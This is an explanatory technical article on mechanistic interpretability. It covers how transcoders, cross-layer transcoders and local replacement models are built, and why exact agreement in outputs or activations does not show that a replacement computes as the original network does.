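# When a replacement model computes differently from the network it stands in for

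## What a replacement model is and how circuits are read from it

A replacement model is a copy of a trained neural network in which researchers have swapped some components for simpler, more readable approximations. Replacement models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which networks produce their outputs, because the components of a large language model are hard to read directly. Researchers train a substitute for the hardest parts, trace the computation through it, and offer the result as an account of the original network. The substitute can produce the same outputs as the original through different steps, which makes the account less accurate.

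### Layers, neurons and features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and passes up through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: an attention pattern sets how much weight each earlier position receives, and a fixed matrix, the OV matrix, transforms what the head moves. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. In symbols, for one layer,

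$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h}\text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Both parts add their output to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Before each part reads the stream, a normalization step divides the vector by a measure of its size. The network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and circuit tracing depends on this.

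Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts directions that are not at right angles (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*). Each concept then involves many neurons, and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

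The remedy is to train a second, much wider representation in which only a few units are non-zero on any token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains that the extra width reduces the need to fit many concepts into few dimensions. Each unit of this representation is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token.

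### Why transcoders made circuits easier to trace

The most common sparse representation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes the activations at one place in the network and reconstructs them from a few features. It describes what the network represents at that place, but not how the network computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed why this makes it hard to find circuits, the subgraphs of a network's computation responsible for particular behaviours. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, so to follow one feature through an MLP to a later feature, a researcher may have to account for all of those neurons and the nonlinearity in each.

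A quick way to estimate an earlier feature's effect on a later one is to multiply the earlier feature's activation by the derivative of the later feature with respect to it. But that derivative runs through the MLP and changes with the input. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames, read before the MLP, helps activate a feature after it. We couldn't infer from this whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without having that effect.

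A transcoder models the step itself. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. In the usual shorthand, a feature reads by its encoder and writes by its decoder. Training minimizes

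$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, with $\lambda$ setting the trade between accuracy and sparsity. Two earlier groups had proposed the idea without exploring it.

The gain for circuit tracing is that the nonlinearity now sits inside the features, and only addition lies between one transcoder's output and the next one's input. On a given token, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer is

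$$z_i \,(f_{\text{dec},i}\cdot f_{\text{enc},j}),$$

where $f_{\text{dec},i}$ and $f_{\text{enc},j}$ are the two features' decoder and encoder vectors. The activation $z_i$ depends on the input; the dot product does not. The same trick works on the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT2-small, a small early language model, and the top scorers included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". They could guess that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames without looking at a single sentence.

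The change of target did not appear to make features harder to interpret. The same authors rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a gap too small to rank the two methods. In networks of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did about as well as SAEs or better on sparsity and on next-token prediction loss after being swapped in. None of these tests measures whether a transcoder computes its output the way the MLP does. The fixed dot product is a property of two transcoders, and it applies to the MLPs only to the extent that the transcoders work as the MLPs do.

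### Cross-layer transcoders

The transcoder above is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), with one for each MLP. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasons to let features span layers. The first is cross-layer superposition. Because layers add to a shared stream, two neighbouring MLPs can work almost in parallel and build one feature jointly, with no intermediate result passing between them. The second is persistence, where a concept that stays in the stream for many layers reappears as a separate feature at each one. In their hypothetical example, two concepts combine into a third over a few layers. Per-layer SAEs produce 13 features for this, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary produces three.

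A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that built the current method around it, define it as follows. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the original network's residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of its MLP there. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

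$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is a sum over features from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the decoder vectors by which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. All layers train together on the sum of two losses:

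$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The norm needs care. $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, laid end to end, so its length is

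$$\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L}\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2}.$$

Multiplying by this length prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking activations and enlarging decoders. The function tanh rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. A feature that writes to ten layers counts once, which matters for features that skip intermediate steps.

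The PLT is the special case in which each feature has only one decoder. If $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ is zero whenever $\ell'$ and $\ell$ differ, the sum for $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ reduces to the single term $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell}a^{\ell}$, and the concatenated norm reduces to the length of one decoder vector. The activation function and sparsity penalty vary between implementations of both kinds.

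The extra decoders increase the compute needed for training. For a network with 18 MLP layers, PLTs need 18 encoder and 18 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 18 encoders and 171 decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. They argue that CLTs still match or beat PLTs given the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features for the same performance.

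CLTs were trained for two networks, a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, an L0 (the average number of features active per token) of 88 and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. In both cases, few enough features are active to study, but Haiku's error is large enough that the method has to account for it.

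### From the transcoder to the local replacement model

Researchers build the replacement model by running the original network with each MLP output replaced by the trained CLT's prediction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Attention works as usual. The features were trained on the original network's residual stream, but in the replacement model they read a stream that earlier approximations have already altered, so errors can compound from layer to layer.

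The largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens, is probably higher. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that the figure comes from one small network and short sequences, and that less strict measures than matching the top token might give a different result. Even with these caveats, 50% agreement is too low to study the replacement as if it were the original.

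For a single prompt the researchers therefore build something closer, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record every attention pattern, every normalization denominator and every MLP output.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values, so that they no longer respond to anything.
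4. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction, as a constant.

On that prompt, every corrected activation and every logit now equals the original's. Step 4 guarantees this whatever the transcoder has learned, but the constants are valid only for that prompt. The result is in effect a very large network of features whose only nonlinearities are the features' activation functions.

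### Edges and graphs

An attribution graph lays out this computation for one prompt. It has four kinds of node: the token embeddings, the active features (one node for each feature and position), the error nodes, which stand for the constants of step 4, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge is

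$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T}\,J_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The sum covers each layer at which the source writes before the target reads. $J$ is the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives, from that write to the target's read. The calculation treats attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs as constants, so $J$ contains only residual connections and the OV matrices of attention heads, weighted by the recorded patterns. The edge excludes effects that pass through another feature, which appear as paths of several edges.

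In a made-up example with a two-dimensional residual stream, a source feature in layer 1 has activation 3, with decoder vectors (0.5, 0) for layer 1 and (0.2, 0.4) for layer 2. The target reads at layer 3, at the same position, with encoder vector (1, 2). No attention head contributes and the denominators equal 1, so $J$ changes nothing. The first write gives 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.5, the second gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, and the edge is 3 × (0.5 + 1.0) = 4.5. With the first decoder alone, as in a PLT, it would be 1.5. If the source were instead at an earlier token, and one head in layer 3 attended to it with recorded weight 0.25 and copied the vector unchanged, the edge would be 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125.

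The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, which JumpReLU compares with the threshold. If the target in the first case also receives 1.0 from the token embedding and −0.5 from an error node, its preactivation is 4.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 5.0. One backward pass from a target yields all of its incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, about a tenth of the total, and then group similar features by hand. In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote each word's initial in the right place, and these lead to features for saying "DAG". Reading a circuit means following such paths from the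 input tokens to the logit.

The word "National" has almost no influence in that graph, and the authors suspect that it contributes mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Holding them fixed can leave out the whole explanation for a prediction. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for the next word traces "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the network attended there.

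Researchers have extended the procedure beyond the models it was first used on. Hanna and Ameisen ran it with PLTs on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. For a sentence about someone who handles financial records, they found features for "accountant" that lead the model to write "an" rather than "a". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the procedure to a model that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps.

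In each case the edges are exact for the local replacement model, but they describe the original network only if that network computes in the same steps. When Lindsey and colleagues proposed cross-layer features, they warned that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original network.

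## Same outputs, same activations, same mechanism: three kinds of agreement

A replacement model can agree with the original network in its outputs, in the activations of each layer, or in the steps it uses to compute them. Researchers have good measures of agreement in outputs and activations, but agreement in steps is harder to measure, and researchers do not all define it the same way.

### Agreement in outputs

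Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between the outputs of the two models. Let $p(x)$ be the original network's probabilities for the next token after a prompt $x$, and $q(x)$ the replacement's. The simplest measure is top-token agreement, the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first:

$$\Pr_x\big[\arg\max_t p_t(x) = \arg\max_t q_t(x)\big].$$

A finer measure is the KL divergence, which compares the whole distributions and is zero only when they are identical:

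$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the replacement gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The top tokens differ, but the divergence is only about 0.007. If the original gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the replacement gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the top tokens match, but the divergence is about 0.55.

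Top-token agreement depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The 50% that Ameisen and colleagues measured for the 18-layer model comes only from tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On such tokens, the original's second most likely token can be nearly as probable as its first, so a small error in the replacement may change the top token. This selection also excludes every token that the original gets wrong, so the 50% does not measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

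Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the output. They also calculate two softer scores from the attribution graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error nodes. On one prompt, a CLT and a set of PLTs had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

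Newer work often reports these graph scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on the small language models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores aren't comparable with the 50% figure because researchers compute them on a graph whose error nodes have already restored the original's output. They don't measure how often the features alone would produce that output.

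Full replacement is difficult in image models too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares PLTs and CLTs in a transformer that processes image patches instead of words. Performance stayed close to the original's when either kind replaced only the late MLPs, but fell when either replaced every MLP at every position. The two kinds behaved very similarly in both cases, even though only CLTs have connections across layers. We could not determine from output agreement alone which of them, if either, computes in the same steps as the network.

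### What 98.7% agreement can rule out

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure far higher than 50% and draws a conclusion about mechanism from it. The paper studies how Qwen-3 models maintain a store of facts about a user through three operations: Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and Read answers a question from the store. The researchers traced circuits with PLTs and ablated the ten most recurrent features for each operation (set their activations to zero). They then compared the change in the probability of the model's answer with the change after ablating random features in the same layers.

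In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this gap was 0.259 for Manage but only 0.004 for Write and 0.012 for Read, neither distinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memory decisions before they can reliably extract or use the facts. They argue that the result can't be explained by poor transcoders missing the small model's Write and Read circuits, because the replacement model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time.

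That inference doesn't hold. The test used 50 prompts per operation, so 98.7% is 148 matches out of 150, each at a single position after a fixed template. For Manage, the template leaves the model only four actions to choose from. Mao and colleagues also don't say whether the replacement model in this test included error terms, although the local replacement model they use for tracing does. If it did, the match was guaranteed up to rounding, even with a transcoder that always outputs zero.

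If the test left out the error terms, 98.7% would be an impressive behavioural result, but it would not rule out the alternative explanation. A transcoder can reproduce an output while spreading one step of the computation over hundreds of features, so that ablating ten of them has little effect. The paper's results suggest that this spreading matters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap for Write rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers ablated 100 features instead of ten. They report this comparison for the three larger models but not for the smallest, where the features were scattered over ten layers.

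Other results in the paper support its conclusion better. The same small-model transcoders did reveal a circuit for Manage, so they can't be useless. The order also reappeared in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a different set of transcoders, where the gap was 0.27 for Manage, 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read. The finding may well be right, but Mao and colleagues note that their causal claims hold only to the extent that the transcoders faithfully decompose the MLPs, and top-token agreement doesn't measure that.

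### Agreement in activations

Activation agreement compares the two models layer by layer. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell}-\bar{y}^{\ell}\|^2},$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ the average output. A value of 0 means perfect prediction, and a value of 1 means the transcoder does no better than always predicting the average.

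Perfect activation agreement would guarantee perfect output agreement on the same inputs. If the prediction for the first MLP is exact, the second layer's features receive the correct residual stream, and if every later prediction is exact too, so are the logits. When predictions are imperfect, activation agreement predicts output agreement much less reliably, because some errors affect the output more than others.

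Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that output agreement and activation agreement can rank the same replacements in opposite orders. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the few dozen most active neurons of each MLP on each token and trained a linear map to correct the resulting output. Measured by KL divergence, this replacement's outputs were closer to the original model's than a transcoder replacement's were, but its FVU was substantially higher. Further trained corrections lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence.

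They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture isn't relevant to the network's behaviour. But part of the neurons' lead may come from training, because the objective for the linear map included the KL divergence itself and the standard transcoder objective does not. This weakens the case for neurons over transcoders, but not the more general point that a replacement can be better on outputs and worse on activations.

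### Sorting a list, step by step

Agreement in mechanism became a separate concern when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal and explicitly preliminary note from Anthropic, describes this as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder is a model of how the network computes, because it maps the MLP's input to its output. It can do this accurately on its training data and still compute the output differently from the MLP.

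Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different procedures. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, insertion sort takes each number in turn, starting with the second, and moves it left to its place among the numbers before it. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position from the left.

| After step | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
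|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The final lists are identical, and so are the lists after the first step. Only the second step shows that the procedures differ. Olah points out that if two sorting algorithms must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Transcoders face a similar constraint, which limits how far their mechanism can diverge, because they have to predict the original network's residual stream at every layer with only one nonlinearity in between.

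Two programs can match after every step and still compute each step differently. One version of selection sort might search for the smallest number from the left and another from the right, and their memory would match after every swap. A replacement for a single MLP in a network can also match its output while computing it differently. Olah built a small example in which a transcoder memorizes one input, although the layer it imitates doesn't treat that input specially.

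A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because a feature in the first layer can write directly to the MLP outputs of every later layer. It can therefore behave like a program that recognizes the list 3, 1, 4, 2, looks up all three memory states of insertion sort, and writes them out in order. The program's memory matches insertion sort's at every step, but the program never computes one state from the state before.

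Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT that matches activations with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function, which would show up as large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that broad training data and the requirement to match every layer reduce this risk, but they don't treat either as a guarantee.

### What should count as the same mechanism

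Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness through perturbations. A researcher changes an activation in the local replacement model, makes the corresponding change in the original, and compares what happens downstream. If $\delta$ is a vector added to the residual stream at some layer and $x^{m}$ is the stream at a later layer $m$, the comparison is between

$$\Delta_{\text{orig}} = x^{m}_{\text{orig}}(\delta)-x^{m}_{\text{orig}}(0) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{rep}} = x^{m}_{\text{rep}}(\delta)-x^{m}_{\text{rep}}(0).$$

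The more closely the replacement's response to a change matches the original network's, the more faithful the replacement is. The paper compares the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. In the paper's tests, the two responses were reasonably similar one layer after the change and diverged over later layers.

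They also distinguish faithfulness from necessity. Two mechanisms may produce the same answer in parallel, so the network can lose either one and still produce that answer. Neither is strictly necessary, but an accurate account would include both.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) defines a circuit as faithful if the features it identifies as causally relevant match the intermediate computations that ablating parts of the original network would reveal. Lange and colleagues built a small network with two MLP layers, the second of which has a single neuron that the network needs to produce its answer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on this network reproduced its activations perfectly but used no features in the second layer, so the CLT is unfaithful by this definition.

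A commenter on their post proposed a different standard, under which faithfulness is really about generalization to inputs outside the training distribution. The commenter cared about an unfaithful circuit only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on such inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two models could multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods, so that even unfamiliar inputs would never separate them. (Other researchers define faithfulness by robustness to ablating the network's parameters.)

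The multiplication example is a good test of all three definitions. Suppose the original computes 23 × 4 by the school method: 3 × 4 = 12, 20 × 4 = 80, and 12 + 80 = 92. The replacement adds 23 four times, getting 23, 46, 69 and then 92. Both methods give the correct answer for every pair of whole numbers.

The replacement is faithful by the commenter's standard, because it would never predict the wrong answer, but unfaithful by the standard of Lange and colleagues. If the part of the original that holds the 12 is ablated, the result is 80. The replacement has no such part, and leaving out one of its additions gives 69.

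The result of the perturbation test depends on where the researcher intervenes. Changing the input from 23 to 24 produces 96 in both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. Now suppose that both models have the same memory locations, much as a replacement model and its original have residual streams of the same form. With the input at 23, adding 1 to the location where the original stores the 12 changes its answer from 92 to 93. The replacement's answer stays at 92 because it doesn't read that location, which shows that the two models use different methods.

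The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to forecast behaviour, since a wrong account does them little harm if its forecasts are always right. It is too weak for anyone who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate step. A researcher who believed the repeated-addition account would search the original network for a running total of 46 and not find one. Another commenter suggested that a single MLP layer could compute the whole function in the small network, and asked whether the missing step then mattered. Lange and colleagues answered that no one-step account of a two-step network can be faithful, because a CLT is meant to show how the original solved the task.

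In practice, the definitions will often agree. Nobody can check every input to a language model, and two mechanisms that differ will usually produce different outputs somewhere. A perturbation is also an unfamiliar input, because it can give the later layers a residual stream that no prompt would produce. Lange and colleagues' definition best states what researchers want to know, and perturbation is the most direct way to test it, but a mismatch can have other causes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect, for example, that some of the mismatch they measured comes from how the local replacement model handles normalization.

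### Faithful accounts and simple ones

Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity, meaning whether a replacement captures the mechanism in the cleanest form. For example, a network might represent a continuous quantity, and a transcoder might approximate it with many separate features, each covering part of the range. This description could be accurate but tedious to read. Olah thinks that makes interpretation more work, whereas unfaithfulness undermines the reason for doing mechanistic interpretability at all. He also expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree.

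When a transcoder describes a computation in many pieces, the network itself may be divided that way. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined features that each respond most strongly at a particular character position in a line of text. Seven of the eight clearest each closely followed the activity of a single neuron across positions, so the division seems to come largely from the network.

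Simplifying a graph can also make it less faithful. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues compared, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduces this path to features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If it happens in the original network, the CLT graph is simpler partly because it leaves out some of the mechanism.

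## Why exact agreement with error nodes says nothing about mechanism

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original network on the prompt it was built for. This exact agreement is no evidence that the two compute in the same way, because the error nodes would produce it for any replacement.

### Why any replacement becomes exact

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads when the original network runs on a prompt, and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that MLP. Let $g^{\ell}$ be any function that turns the stream into a vector of the right size. The error node holds the constant

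$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - g^{\ell}(x^{\ell}).$$

In the local replacement model, whose quantities carry a tilde, the MLP's place is taken by

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = g^{\ell}(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) + e^{\ell}.$$

The proof goes layer by layer. Both models start from the same token embeddings, and the first attention layer adds the same vector in both because the local model uses the recorded attention patterns and normalization denominators. So $\tilde{x}^{1} = x^{1}$. Now suppose that the streams agree up to layer $\ell$. Then

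$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = g^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) + y^{\ell} - g^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = y^{\ell}.$$

The MLP outputs agree and the next attention layer again adds the same vector in both models, so $\tilde{x}^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell+1}$. Repeating this step up to the last layer gives identical logits. The argument still holds for a cross-layer transcoder, where $g^{\ell}$ also depends on the streams at earlier layers, because those streams already agree.

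The proof holds for any $g^{\ell}$. It could have random weights, or come from a transcoder trained on a different network of the same width. It could also return zero for every input, in which case each error node would hold a whole MLP output and the attribution graph would contain no features. In each case, the replacement model with error nodes would match the original's logits exactly, so the match doesn't distinguish a good transcoder from a bad one.

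### An example with one number

Suppose the original network computes the absolute value $|x|$ and the replacement computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which matches $|x|$ for negative numbers and is zero for positive ones. At $x = 3$ the original gives 3 and the replacement gives 0, so the error node is 3. The local model fitted at this input is $\text{ReLU}(-x) + 3$.

| Input | Original | Replacement alone | Original minus replacement | Local model fitted at 3 |
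|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The local model is exact at 3 and wrong at the other two inputs. At −1, the replacement alone would have been right, but adding the constant from 3 makes the result wrong.

The graph at $x = 3$ is no better. The replacement's only feature is inactive there, so the output receives 3 from the error node and nothing from the input, although the original's output depends entirely on the input. If the researcher fits the local model at $x = -1$ instead, the error is zero and the graph correctly shows the input activating a feature that produces the output. The local model is exact in both cases, even though the same replacement gives an empty explanation in the first and a correct one in the second.

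The example also shows what determines the mismatch. The true error, $e(x) = |x| - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, changes with the input, but the local model freezes it at its value for the original prompt, $e(a)$. At any other input, the difference between the original and the local model is exactly

$$e(x) - e(a),$$

which is 4 − 3 = 1 at $x = 4$ and 0 − 3 = −3 at $x = -1$. A local model therefore responds correctly to a change only if the part that the transcoder failed to reconstruct would have stayed the same. In a deep network, mismatches at early layers also alter the inputs to later ones.

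### How far the Taylor comparison goes

The comparison that Ameisen and colleagues draw with a Taylor approximation is useful as a warning about distance, but it's too generous about what happens nearby. A first-order Taylor approximation of a function $f$ around a point $a$ is

$$T(x) = f(a) + f'(a)(x-a).$$

It matches both the value and the slope of $f$ at $a$. The local replacement model,

$$\tilde{f}(x) = g(x) + f(a) - g(a),$$

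matches the value, but its slope at $a$ is $g'(a)$, which comes from the transcoder. Adding a constant can't correct a slope.

For a small change $\delta$ in the input, and a smooth $f$, the Taylor approximation is wrong by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$, while the local model is wrong by about $(f'(a) - g'(a))\,\delta$. Halving $\delta$ cuts the Taylor error to a quarter but the local model's error only to a half. The original's response also halves, so the local model's error remains the same fraction of that response. In the example, moving from 3 to 3.1 raises the original's output by 0.1 and leaves the local model's output unchanged. The Taylor approximation of $|x|$ around 3 is $x$, which is exact for every positive input.

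So even a slight perturbation can break the agreement. It doesn't have to, because a transcoder that computes as the MLP does will have the right slopes. Experiments are needed to tell whether real transcoders have them, and in the 18-layer model the responses drifted apart over later layers.

### What the two graph scores measure

Since the logits always match, researchers need some other way to tell how much work the features are doing. The completeness and replacement scores serve this purpose. Both start from the edges of the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix $A$ gives the share of each node's input that comes directly from each other node. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of one node on another:

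$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

For an output logit $t$, the replacement score, which weighs the influence of the input tokens against that of the error nodes, is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{inputs}} B_{t,i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{inputs}} B_{t,i} + \sum_{r \in \text{errors}} B_{t,r}}.$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It takes the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares with weights $w_n$ for the influence of each node $n$ on the output:

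$$C = \frac{\sum_n w_n\big(1 - \sum_{r \in \text{errors}} A_{n,r}\big)}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

A simple chain shows how completeness and the replacement score differ. Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. That feature gets its input in the same proportions from an earlier feature and an error node, and the earlier feature does so from an input token and an error node. Completeness is 0.8 because each node gets 80% of its input from something other than an error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 because each step loses a fifth of what remains. With one feature fewer, completeness would still be 0.8 but the replacement score would be 0.64.

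For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. This gap probably comes mostly from the CLT's shorter paths. The completeness scores are 0.80 and 0.78, so the two kinds of transcoder account for nearly the same share at each step. But paths average 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a PLT, and 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, while 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths come from a separate comparison. If the original network takes the longer path, a CLT gains a higher replacement score by leaving steps out.

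The scores also depend on how much of the graph the researcher keeps. On a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", the graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain in a follow-up on the interpretability website Neuronpedia that they add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. The total stays the same, so the graph remains exact even if the researcher deletes every feature.

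The scores measure how much of the influence in the graph passes through features that a person can try to interpret. If a score is low, the graph leaves most of the computation unexplained, whatever its features seem to show. A high score means that the graph gives a nearly complete account of the replacement model, which may compute differently from the original network.

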